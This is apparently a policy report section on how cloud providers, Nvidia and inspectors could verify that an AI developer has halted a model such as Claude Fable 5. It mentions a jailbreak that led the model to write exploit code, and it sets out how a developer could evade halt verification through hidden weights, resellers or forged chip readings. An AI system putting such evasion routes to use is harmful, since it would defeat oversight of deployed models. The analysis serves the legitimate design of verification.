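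AWS could have made a stronger statement about Bedrock than the one it posted. Its documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists three identifiers for the model on Bedrock: a basic one, one for routing within the United States and one for routing worldwide. Charges for all three appear on customers' AWS bills. AWS could have added up the charges under every identifier for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and reported that the totals were zero from revocation until the models returned.

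An independent auditor could then have tested that report against a sample of customers' bills and the logs of the machines that served the model. The logs matter because bills omit requests that AWS didn't charge for, such as those from its own testers. With both sources, the auditor might have been able to offer reasonable assurance about Bedrock.

Microsoft and Google would have had to produce the same figures for their own platforms, and Anthropic for everything it ran itself, including Claude Platform on AWS. When the developer wants to be believed, as here, those statements should be fairly easy to produce from billing records.

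A cloud provider can hold more than usage counts. When AWS introduced the successor model, Fable 5.1, in September 2026, it described a mode in which it keeps customers' prompts and outputs for human safety review without having to share them with Anthropic. That makes AWS a better witness, because the developer doesn't control the records. But AWS also plans to let eligible customers store this material in their own accounts, under their own encryption keys. A verifier would then need each customer's permission to read it, though AWS should still have the billing totals.

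### Amazon as host, investor and competitor

Amazon's position made it an awkward witness, as the events leading to the suspension showed. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code that exploited one. Reporters traced the government's order to this finding.

Amazon has said little on the record. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon did not confirm whether it had spoken to officials about Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. People familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan a fuller account. They said that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak,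 and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials scheduled for another reason. The officials reportedly encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy reportedly did so the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, and cited a Politico source who said the government had asked for feedback. According to Axios, Amazon called officials that night to share a report on the jailbreak, but at least five other companies also called.

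Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers found the method but disputes its importance. It tested eight other models, some of them much less capable, and reports that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Administration officials disagreed, and one called Anthropic's response to the problem reckless in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. By the end of June, relations between Anthropic and Amazon had recovered, at least publicly. Herzog praised Anthropic's openness, and Anthropic was drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with its three cloud hosts, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which gives them a role in deciding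 which problems should count as serious.

Amazon also has a lot of money at stake. GeekWire puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion since 2023, with plans for as much as $20 billion more. Amazon doesn't disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but Fortune (2026) cites estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on the holding in the first quarter of 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a company filing that records upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion for the second quarter. Anthropic has in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years.

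The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports from Amazon's filings that $8 billion of Amazon's notes are converting to nonvoting preferred stock. This limits Amazon's power over Anthropic's decisions, but not what Amazon would lose if Anthropic's value fell.

Amazon's interests would conflict if it acted as a verifier. It is an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it, so it would lose money if it exposed a false claim by the company and the penalties and scandal hurt Anthropic. Amazon also sells its own AI models, and other developers' models through Bedrock, so it could gain from a longer halt. Someone reading an AWS attestation couldn't tell which interest had influenced it more.

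The June events count somewhat in Amazon's favour. If the reports are right, Amazon raised a problem with a company in which it had invested billions, with severe consequences for that company, so a financial stake evidently doesn't guarantee silence. But Amazon's researchers learned of the jailbreak by testing a product that was open to any customer. Amazon could tell the government about it without disclosing anything it held in confidence as Anthropic's host, so the episode is poor evidence that AWS would reveal a customer's usage records. Amazon also took its concerns to officials in private and declined to discuss them in public. A rival checking whether a halt was real would have learned nothing from a cloud provider that behaved this way.

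Google's incentives are different, because it both hosts Claude and competes with Anthropic. If Google reported that a halted Claude model was still running on its cloud, a reader might suspect it of trying to damage a rival. A report that the model was off would be more believable because of the rivalry, since Google would have had something to gain by finding otherwise. Owning shares in Anthropic would weaken that inference, and Amazon is not the only cloud company that does. According to AllMind, hyperscalers supplied $15 billion of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, of which only $5 billion came from Amazon.

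## Microsoft's inquiry into the Israeli military's use of Azure

Amazon wouldn't say publicly what it had told officials about Anthropic's models, but Microsoft was more open in 2025 when it investigated a customer that was not an AI developer. Journalists had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, published some of the findings and cut off part of the customer's service. Nobody had promised to halt anything, but this is the best-documented example of a cloud provider checking what a customer does on its machines, and a provider asked to confirm a halt would face most of the same limits.

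### Two reviews with different answers

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 (recounted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*). Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its cloud or AI tools had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

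On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published an investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The unit reportedly used a separate area of Azure to store millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The reporters used leaked company documents and interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli military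 denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data.

On 15 August Microsoft appointed the law firm Covington & Burling to review the claims, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

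Within a few months, Microsoft went from finding no breach to finding enough evidence to act, most likely because Covington had something specific to look for. The Guardian had named a unit, a country and a rough volume of data, and Microsoft called the new allegations precise. Business records are much more useful for confirming a tip than for finding a problem nobody has described. The same would probably be true when verifying a halt. If a cloud provider were told that a named account was still getting answers from a halted model, it could check that account's records. Without such a tip, someone would have to guess where to look.

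### Working from the provider's own records

Microsoft set a rule that nobody would open the ministry's files. According to Smith, the reviewers used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that Covington and its technical consultants had followed this rule throughout the investigation.

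These records can show how much storage a customer used and in which country, but not whether the files were phone calls. Staff correspondence can partly fill that gap, because people who sell and maintain a service discuss what it is for. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had informed Microsoft's Israeli executives it was running out of space for audio files. The source added that the rest was easy to work out. If a developer secretly kept running a model it was supposed to have stopped, the cloud provider's account managers and engineers might likewise have written something revealing about it.

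This evidence is reliable only if the staff who wrote it were candid. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, as did several managers from its governance division. Microsoft's published summary does not mention these departures. A cloud provider's headquarters could therefore attest in good faith to something its local staff knew to be false. The risk is greatest with important customers, whose engineers may work with the provider's engineers every day.

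Smith also acknowledged that The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers. The most important evidence about the customer's conduct therefore came from people Microsoft couldn't question and a newspaper that had made no commitments to Microsoft.

Outsiders can check very little of what the inquiry found. Before it ended, rights groups demanded in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* that Microsoft publish its findings. Microsoft's summary does not name the unit, give any quantity of data or identify which parts of The Guardian's report the evidence failed to support. Microsoft wrote the summary itself, and it includes no signed statement from Covington. Both reviews were "attorney-directed", which usually helps a company keep the underlying work confidential.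 This may be a reasonable way to manage legal risk, but a sceptical rival would want to know which records the reviewers searched, for which dates, and with what gaps.

### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft told the ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions and services, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft says it also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The ministry kept many of its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity services.

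By then the data had apparently left the Netherlands. The Guardian, as relayed by GeekWire, reported that Unit 8200 seemed to have moved it within days of the August article and had planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's request for comment, so the destination remains unconfirmed. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), Israeli news outlets quoted military officials as saying that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data beforehand, and that the military's operations were not damaged. The officials had an obvious reason to say so, but seven weeks' warning would have given the unit plenty of time to prepare.

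The unit might not have needed another cloud provider to continue the surveillance. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and when the Associated Press asked how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of them, the company wouldn't answer, SecurityWeek reported.

Microsoft could truthfully have signed a statement that it disabled certain named subscriptions on 25 September, but not that the surveillance had stopped. The surveillance could have continued on the customer's other subscriptions, other companies' clouds or the military's own servers. An AWS attestation that a developer's account no longer had access to a halted model would have the same limit.

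Microsoft could have checked more of its own cloud without opening any files. Its storage records would have shown if thousands of terabytes had left the disabled subscriptions and a similar amount had appeared in another of the ministry's subscriptions. AI models are harder to track because they are so small. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the military data reportedly stored in the Netherlands, and few people would notice it moving. A developer that sells through several clouds may not have to move anything, because each already has a copy. It would need more chips wherever it shifted the work, but only the company supplying them would see the increase.

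Microsoft's action also gave customers a reason to choose a supplier less likely to investigate them. Berger warns that if private companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies may stop relying on them, especially foreign ones. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved large parts of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to a Globes report relayed by The Decoder. Microsoft's inquiry may not have been the main cause, since Amazon and Google already had a large Israeli government contract, Nimbus, under which they built data centres in Israel to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Still, a cloud provider that volunteered to report on its AI customers would risk losing business to competitors that did not.

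### What cloud contracts allow

Microsoft described its refusal to open files as a matter of principle, but contracts often require the same restraint. In its standard Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use a customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It also promises not to disclose content to any government or third party except to meet legal obligations. Confirming to a rival that a customer's service has stopped fits none of these exceptions.

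The agreement protects business data less strongly. Its confidentiality clause covers AWS's confidential information and binds only the customer, while a separate privacy notice covers the customer's account information. AWS is therefore freer to disclose how much a customer used than what the customer stored, though a large customer would probably negotiate stricter terms.

That confidentiality clause also forbids customers from communicating publicly about their use of the services. Read literally, it means a developer on standard terms would need Amazon's agreement before announcing that it had stopped serving a model on AWS. AWS is unlikely to enforce this against a company whose models it advertises, but a developer planning to publish evidence of a halt would be wise to get written permission.

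AWS has much broader powers to stop a service than to investigate one. It can suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use creates a security risk, could expose AWS to liability or materially breaches the agreement. It can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or at once to comply with the law or requests from government bodies. After most ordinary terminations, the customer has another 30 days to retrieve its content if it has paid its bills. A developer that closed its account could therefore take the weights with it, and an attestation that the account had closed would not show where they went.

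Microsoft says its Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct for AI services bind the Israeli ministry as they do other customers, and prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. These rules gave the company grounds to act, but the reviewers still had to judge compliance without seeing the files. In October 2024 Google Cloud added a clause on generative AI safety and abuse to the suspension section of its terms. A power to suspend helps when a provider already suspects a violation, but it doesn't require the provider to look for one or permit it to tell a competitor what it found.

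The published terms may also differ from those the largest AI developers have agreed to. Google Cloud's online terms don't apply to customers who have signed a separate "offline" agreement (Google Cloud, 2026). A developer that spends billions of dollars on computing will almost certainly have such an agreement, and outsiders rarely see them.

Audits in standard contracts mostly let the customer check the provider, not the other way round. One reason is Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It applies when one organisation, the controller, hires another, the processor, to handle personal data for it. The processor must act only on the controller's documented instructions unless European or national law requires otherwise. It must also give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance with the Article, and allow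 audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints.

A cloud provider that holds personal data for an AI developer is usually the processor, or works for another processor under matching obligations. The developer may inspect the provider, which gets no corresponding right in return. A provider that opened users' conversations to find out which model had written them would exceed its instructions. Under the same Article, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use personal data takes on a controller's legal responsibilities for that use.

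A willing developer could use this right to appoint an auditor to visit its cloud providers, check their records and report on the halt, so that the evidence came from a company other than the developer. But Article 28 covers only the protection of personal data, so the developer would need a wider contractual right to have the auditor examine chip use or stored weights.

### What American law forbids and allows

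The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, restricts what companies may reveal about communications they hold for others. Section 2702 (18 U.S.C. 2702) applies to companies that offer the public email or messaging, and to those that offer the public storage or computer processing, which the Act calls remote computing services. Cloud providers can fall into both groups. The section treats the contents of communications differently from other customer records.

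| What the provider holds | Volunteering it to an American government body | Volunteering it to anyone else, such as a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of communications | Forbidden, with exceptions that include consent and emergencies | Forbidden, with exceptions that include consent |
| Other records, such as hours of use and bills | Forbidden, with exceptions that include consent and emergencies | Allowed |

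During a halt, the Act would let a cloud provider tell a rival laboratory how many chip-hours a developer used last month, but would generally forbid it to volunteer the same figure to the Commerce Department. Congress mainly wanted to keep the government from collecting customer data without legal process. The government can still demand basic details, such as the types of service a customer used and how it paid, with a subpoena, but generally needs a court order or a warrant for fuller usage records. The Act defines a government body as a federal, state or local one, so the ban on volunteering records doesn't extend to foreign governments, although other laws may prevent disclosure abroad.

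The emergency exception lets a provider volunteer information to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait. A provider that discovered a dangerous model still running in secret might be able to rely on this, but the exception would be of little use for routine monthly confirmations.

Most of the evidence that a service has stopped consists of records, which are less protected than contents. Records include counts of requests, hours of chip use and the technical measurements a provider takes from its own machines. Users' prompts and the model's answers are contents. Weights are harder to classify because the Act defines contents by the meaning of a communication, and a file of numbers that a developer uploads to run doesn't fit that definition well. A cautious provider would treat weights as contents, and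 a contractual promise like AWS's would usually protect them however the Act classified them.

Consent removes most of these obstacles. If the customer agrees, the provider may release its records to anyone, including the government. A remote computing service may also release the contents if the subscriber consents. A developer that rents bare machines is the subscriber, so its consent alone could permit both kinds of disclosure under section 2702. But the developer will have made privacy promises to its own users, and European law may also protect those users, so the developer could still be liable to them for handing over their conversations.

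On a managed platform such as Bedrock, the accounts belong to the cloud provider's customers, so the developer can't consent to the release of their records, and asking each customer would be impractical. The provider could instead publish the total number of requests across all accounts, as AWS could have done for Fable 5. Section 2702 has no special rule for totals, but a total of zero would reveal almost nothing about any one customer.

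A provider can also refuse to release the records even when the customer consents, for example because it would rather stay out of a dispute between two AI companies. A developer that wants to be able to prove a halt would have to secure the provider's cooperation by contract in advance.

### An attestation clause

A workable clause should identify the model by its weights rather than a product name and give exact times, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. It should cover every account that the developer or its affiliates control, since the ministry had hundreds of subscriptions and Microsoft disabled only some of them. It should also specify which records the provider will search. The provider could then state what the search did not cover, as Microsoft did when it acknowledged that its reviews excluded customers' own servers and other companies' clouds.

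The developer's consent would have to last as long as the halt. Otherwise the developer could withdraw it just before secretly restarting the model. The clause could make consent irrevocable for an agreed period, or require the provider to tell everyone who receives the attestations if the developer withdraws it. The clause should also specify whether the provider may open any files. A modest permission would let the provider compute a digital fingerprint of each large file in the developer's storage and compare it with the fingerprint of the halted weights. This would find exact copies without anyone reading the files, but it would miss a copy that the developer had altered even slightly or encrypted with a key the provider didn't hold.

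The clause also has to say who receives the result. Sending usage figures directly to a competitor would expose the developer's business and could create antitrust problems. The provider could instead give the detailed records to an independent auditor, who would tell the competitor only whether the evidence supported the claim of a halt. The competitor would have a legal right to rely on that answer only if the contract granted one. The standard AWS agreement gives outsiders no rights, apart from its provisions on compensation for certain legal claims.

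Liability for errors is probably the hardest term to negotiate, because a mistake could be very expensive. If the provider wrongly reported that the model was still running, the developer could lose customers and face penalties. Under its standard terms, AWS accepts no liability for lost profits and caps most claims at what the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months. If the provider wrongly confirmed the halt, a rival that had kept its own model offline would have lost revenue for nothing. The rival would have no claim under the developer's contract and would have to rely on whatever protection the law gives people who trust a careless statement.

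A provider is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for a report that earns it little money, but if it risks nothing, readers have less reason to trust the report. A compromise might be for the provider to pay a fixed sum for a careless attestation, and nothing for an error that the report had already listed among its limits. The provider could also be required to correct a mistake within a few days of learning of it, and to give the developer a chance to respond before it reports a breach. Microsoft gave the ministry a similar chance. The time to respond should be short, because a developer that is cheating could use it to move the service.

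The rules also need to cover customers that leave a provider. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off, and an attestation covering only the remaining accounts would not have revealed the move. The provider could promise to report when the developer closes an account or gives up a large share of its chips during the halt. The report wouldn't show where the work had gone, but an auditor could ask the developer and then check with the new supplier. That check would work only if the new supplier had signed a similar clause, so a developer that agreed to a halt would also have to promise to use only suppliers that had signed one.

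## Nvidia and checks on chips after they are sold

A developer that has promised to stop a service could move it to a supplier that no verifier knows about. That supplier probably bought its chips from Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's AI chips, so Nvidia may know of a data centre that the developer did not disclose. Nvidia also repairs chips and updates their software for years after selling them, and in late 2025 it announced a program that reports on the chips while they run.

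### Sales, repairs and support

Nvidia's sales records could help most with completeness. In the invented example of a developer with a million chips, two honest cloud providers could account for only 800,000. If the developer had bought the 150,000 chips in its own data centres directly from Nvidia, Nvidia's sales records would include them. The developer didn't write those records, and Nvidia would usually have made them long before the halt.

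The records are less reliable when chips change hands. Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, which resell them in servers, so the first buyer often isn't the company that runs the chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged people associated with a large server manufacturer with sending billions of dollars' worth of AI servers through Southeast Asia to buyers in China. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, in *Verifying the Stack* (2026), notes that nobody detected the alleged scheme for a long time. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into mainland China by the end of 2025.

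In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how chips are usually smuggled to China. A shell company or distributor legally imports them into a third country, relabels them and ships them on, and the shell company then disappears. A developer hiding a service could use an intermediary in much the same way, and would need far fewer chips.

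Nvidia's records also leave out its competitors' chips. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and rent them out. Anthropic has committed to using Amazon's, so a full count of Anthropic's computing would need figures from Amazon, which is also its host and investor.

Nvidia can use repairs to correct some errors in the sales records. It handles warranty claims and returns by serial number, so when an owner sends back a faulty chip, Nvidia can learn who has it now and compare that with the original buyer. But this works only for chips that break, and an owner who wants to avoid notice can buy a replacement instead of claiming on the warranty.

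Nvidia might occasionally learn what a chip is doing through its support contracts. An engineer who asks for help with a crash may have to describe the software that crashed, and perhaps the model. Like the emails that Microsoft's reviewers searched, such a request could help confirm a tip about a hidden service. Support requests would not work for routine checks, because customers whose machines work well have no reason to send them.

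A halt changes almost nothing in any of these records. A chip that serves the model on Monday, before the halt, and trains a new one on Tuesday keeps the same owner, serial number and warranty.

### Software that watches running chips

Nvidia's monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, could come closer. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional way for data centre operators to find faults, save power and spot idle chips. The operator installs a small software agent on each machine. The agent sends measurements to an online service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view all its chips together or only those at one location. The agent cannot change how the chips work, and Nvidia publishes the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects.

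Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data collected, including each chip's serial number, the machine's public and private network addresses, the time it last started, and the chip's clock speed and memory use. The service also shows operators how busy their chips are. Rahman and Tajdari used similar readings to separate training from other work, so Nvidia could perhaps do that too. Nvidia would still have trouble telling which model was answering requests, for the same reasons a cloud provider does.

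Memory readings could help show that chips were not running a model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model has to be spread across at least 13 of them. If the chips in a hall had almost nothing in memory throughout the halt, they could hardly have been running it. Few companies leave expensive chips empty, though, so this would mostly help with halls that the developer had shut down.

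A verifier would also need to know that the readings were genuine. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects evidence about a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip signs this evidence with a built-in key, and an Nvidia service checks it against expected values. A pass indicates that the chip is authentic and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. As Nvidia describes the system, however, the signature does not cover the figures for how busy the chip is, so a customer could still forge those.

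Nvidia offers the signed check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can run the agent but not the check.

The operator also decides which machines get the agent. The invented developer could install it on 120,000 of the 150,000 chips in its own data centres, and the other 30,000 would never appear on the dashboard. Someone would have to compare the list of reporting chips with the sales records to notice that any were missing, and Nvidia is one of the few companies that could do this.

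### From an option to a requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neocloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The requirement is meant to fight smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by BIS, the American export-control agency. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, and that the company would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips were where they should be.

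*Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) reports that the software gives only an approximate location. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose.

The requirement covers foreign neoclouds, which are a likely hiding place because small suppliers like these could each run a few copies of a halted model. But the announcement did not extend it to American neoclouds, hyperscalers or developers' own data centres, where most of a large American developer's chips are likely to be. The 100,000 chips already covered, across all of Nvidia's customers, would equal a tenth of the invented developer's supply.

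Detection would not stop the service either. When Nvidia first described the software, Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that Nvidia could not switch off chips it found in the wrong country. It could tell the government or refuse to sell the customer more chips.

Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, so readers have reason to wonder how hard it was looking for diverted ones. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips, while journalists and prosecutors were finding some. An industry group that included Nvidia argued that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Huang left his post for 11 days in late 2026 after admitting to affairs, including one with a woman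 whose Singapore-based company was under investigation for export-control violations. Nvidia announced its new requirement soon after he returned, in the week senators questioned him. Under that much pressure, Nvidia may well monitor its customers more strictly, but it also has a strong interest in reporting that they are following the rules.

### Approving who may rent

Nvidia reportedly tried a more direct way to influence who uses its chips. In July 2026 it launched the AI Compute Partnership, under which it promised to rent capacity in cloud providers' new AI data centres and guaranteed the providers a minimum revenue. The commitments came to $36 billion by late August. *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had told some of these providers they could lease its chips only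 to customers it approved. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had put some deals on hold because partners resented the interference and people inside the company worried about antitrust scrutiny.

Nvidia denied having paused the programme. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the business model was "still in place" and was evolving because of high demand. That does not settle whether Nvidia had demanded the right to approve tenants. Morales separately reports that Nvidia warned neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49%, which a neocloud can do only if it knows who its clients are.

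A rule requiring Nvidia's approval for each cloud customer would give Nvidia a list of tenants, which would be useful for confirming a halt. If the cloud behind the invented developer's reseller had been under such a rule, someone would at least have had to ask who was using those 50,000 chips. But the list would show only who had permission to rent, and an approved tenant could still run any model or let another company use its account.

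The same rule would make Nvidia a less suitable verifier. A supplier that can refuse a developer's application for chips can use that power to help a favoured customer, and developers would hesitate to share details of their operations with it. Nvidia would also have a financial stake in the halt if it had guaranteed a data centre's revenue, because it would have to cover the shortfall if the halt left the chips there idle.

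### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some monitoring. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

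On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep the Act in the final defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that Scott's was the last approval needed. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor them as inventory. Chip makers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The department would also study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

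The Act does not specify a tracking method. Transformer describes a popular candidate in which a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip supposedly in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100 chips.

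A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where its owner claims, but it can't locate a missing one.

The Act would help verify a halt mainly by making exported chips easier to track. It would not cover chips in American data centres, since it applies to exports. Chip makers would send their warnings to the American government, so a rival that had stopped its own service in return would not receive them. The tracking would also confirm only a chip's location, and a chip in the right building can still be running the halted model.

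Alvarez & Marsal reports that the bill's sponsor has a more ambitious idea, which is to make chips need a renewable licence to keep working. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a chip by refusing to renew its licence. This could severely punish a developer for breaking a promise, but it would be a crude way to enforce a halt because it would stop all the work on the chip, including models the developer was free to serve.

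### An inspector at a Saudi supercomputer

Some export licences already place an outside inspector on site. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia runs the Shaheen III supercomputer, which includes Nvidia chips that needed an American licence. Alvarez & Marsal says it is the "third-party security consultant" for this part of the machine, with the Commerce Department's approval.

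The firm groups the work of such a regime into six areas:

- the physical and network security of the data centre
- the identity of users and the projects for which they have permission
- background checks on staff and the risk of insiders stealing technology
- the operator's owners and any foreign influence over them
- the chips' path from purchase to disposal, with an inventory by serial number, and controls on exporting trained weights
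- continuous monitoring, with a duty to escalate problems and report them

Alvarez & Marsal describes only in general terms who should receive the monitoring reports. The monitoring should be "transparent to the licensing authority", which for these chips is BIS, and the government should validate the reports. The paper does not make clear whether the consultant at KAUST reports to BIS directly or through the university. The firm lists outside oversight as a cost of running such a programme, which suggests that the operator pays for it.

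An inspector with access to chip serial numbers, project permissions and monitoring data could confirm far more about a halt than Nvidia could. The inspector could use the serial numbers to see whether every chip in the building was included in the check, and the permissions to see what each user was supposed to be doing. At KAUST, a committee that has evaluated research proposals since 2009 also took on the checks that the export licence required. If a model was supposed to be off, the inspector could compare the approved projects with the monitoring data and look for work that didn't match.

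KAUST accepted an inspector because it needed an export licence to get the chips. Those trying to verify a halt usually lack that leverage. An American developer whose chips are already in the United States needs no export licence, so BIS has nothing comparable to withhold.

Verification also takes time to set up. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a large programme starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months before it can run under full verification, at a single-digit percentage of its total cost. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so an inspector could have helped only if already in place and permitted to check whether the service had stopped.

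Alvarez & Marsal says an inspector can only partly solve the problem of checking what chips are used for, because the inspector faces the same confidentiality limits as a cloud provider. The firm also warns of "vicarious use", in which an authorised customer serves its own customers, whom the inspector can't easily observe. A developer could exploit this by supplying the halted model through a research partner with a legitimate account.

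Alvarez & Marsal sells outside inspections, and its paper recommends making them a permanent part of export policy. The paper's two success stories are KAUST and the assurance system of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The firm's specialists helped design G42's system while at another firm. The paper discloses both interests and asks readers to weigh its analysis accordingly. It does not settle how the government should accredit inspectors, manage their conflicts of interest and decide who is liable for mistakes, all of which matter to a rival deciding whether to trust an inspector.

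The Alvarez & Marsal paper cites the June 2026 suspension as a reason for organisations to run AI on their own verified machines, where no cloud company can cut them off. This would make a halt harder to enforce, because a copy of a model on such a machine would keep running after the developer and every cloud had stopped serving it, and only the inspector would be able to notice.

### China's objection to the H20

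A foreign government may see a chip maker's monitoring as a threat. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government had agreed to let sales resume only weeks earlier. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip, and to submit supporting documents.

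The regulator drew its reasons largely from the American debate. It cited lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips (the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May) and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and in August it argued against adding them, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia said a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, would also give hackers a way in. When it announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December, Nvidia repeated that its chips had no back doors and stressed that customers would install and manage the software themselves.

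The denial did not win back the Chinese market. In August 2025 the press reported that Chinese officials were advising companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and in September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. No public evidence of a back door in the H20 has emerged. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may have been partly a convenient argument. American policy changed several times in the same period, so it is hard to say how much business Nvidia lost because of the accusation. According to Eastland, Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026, but it has stopped selling the H200 there under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

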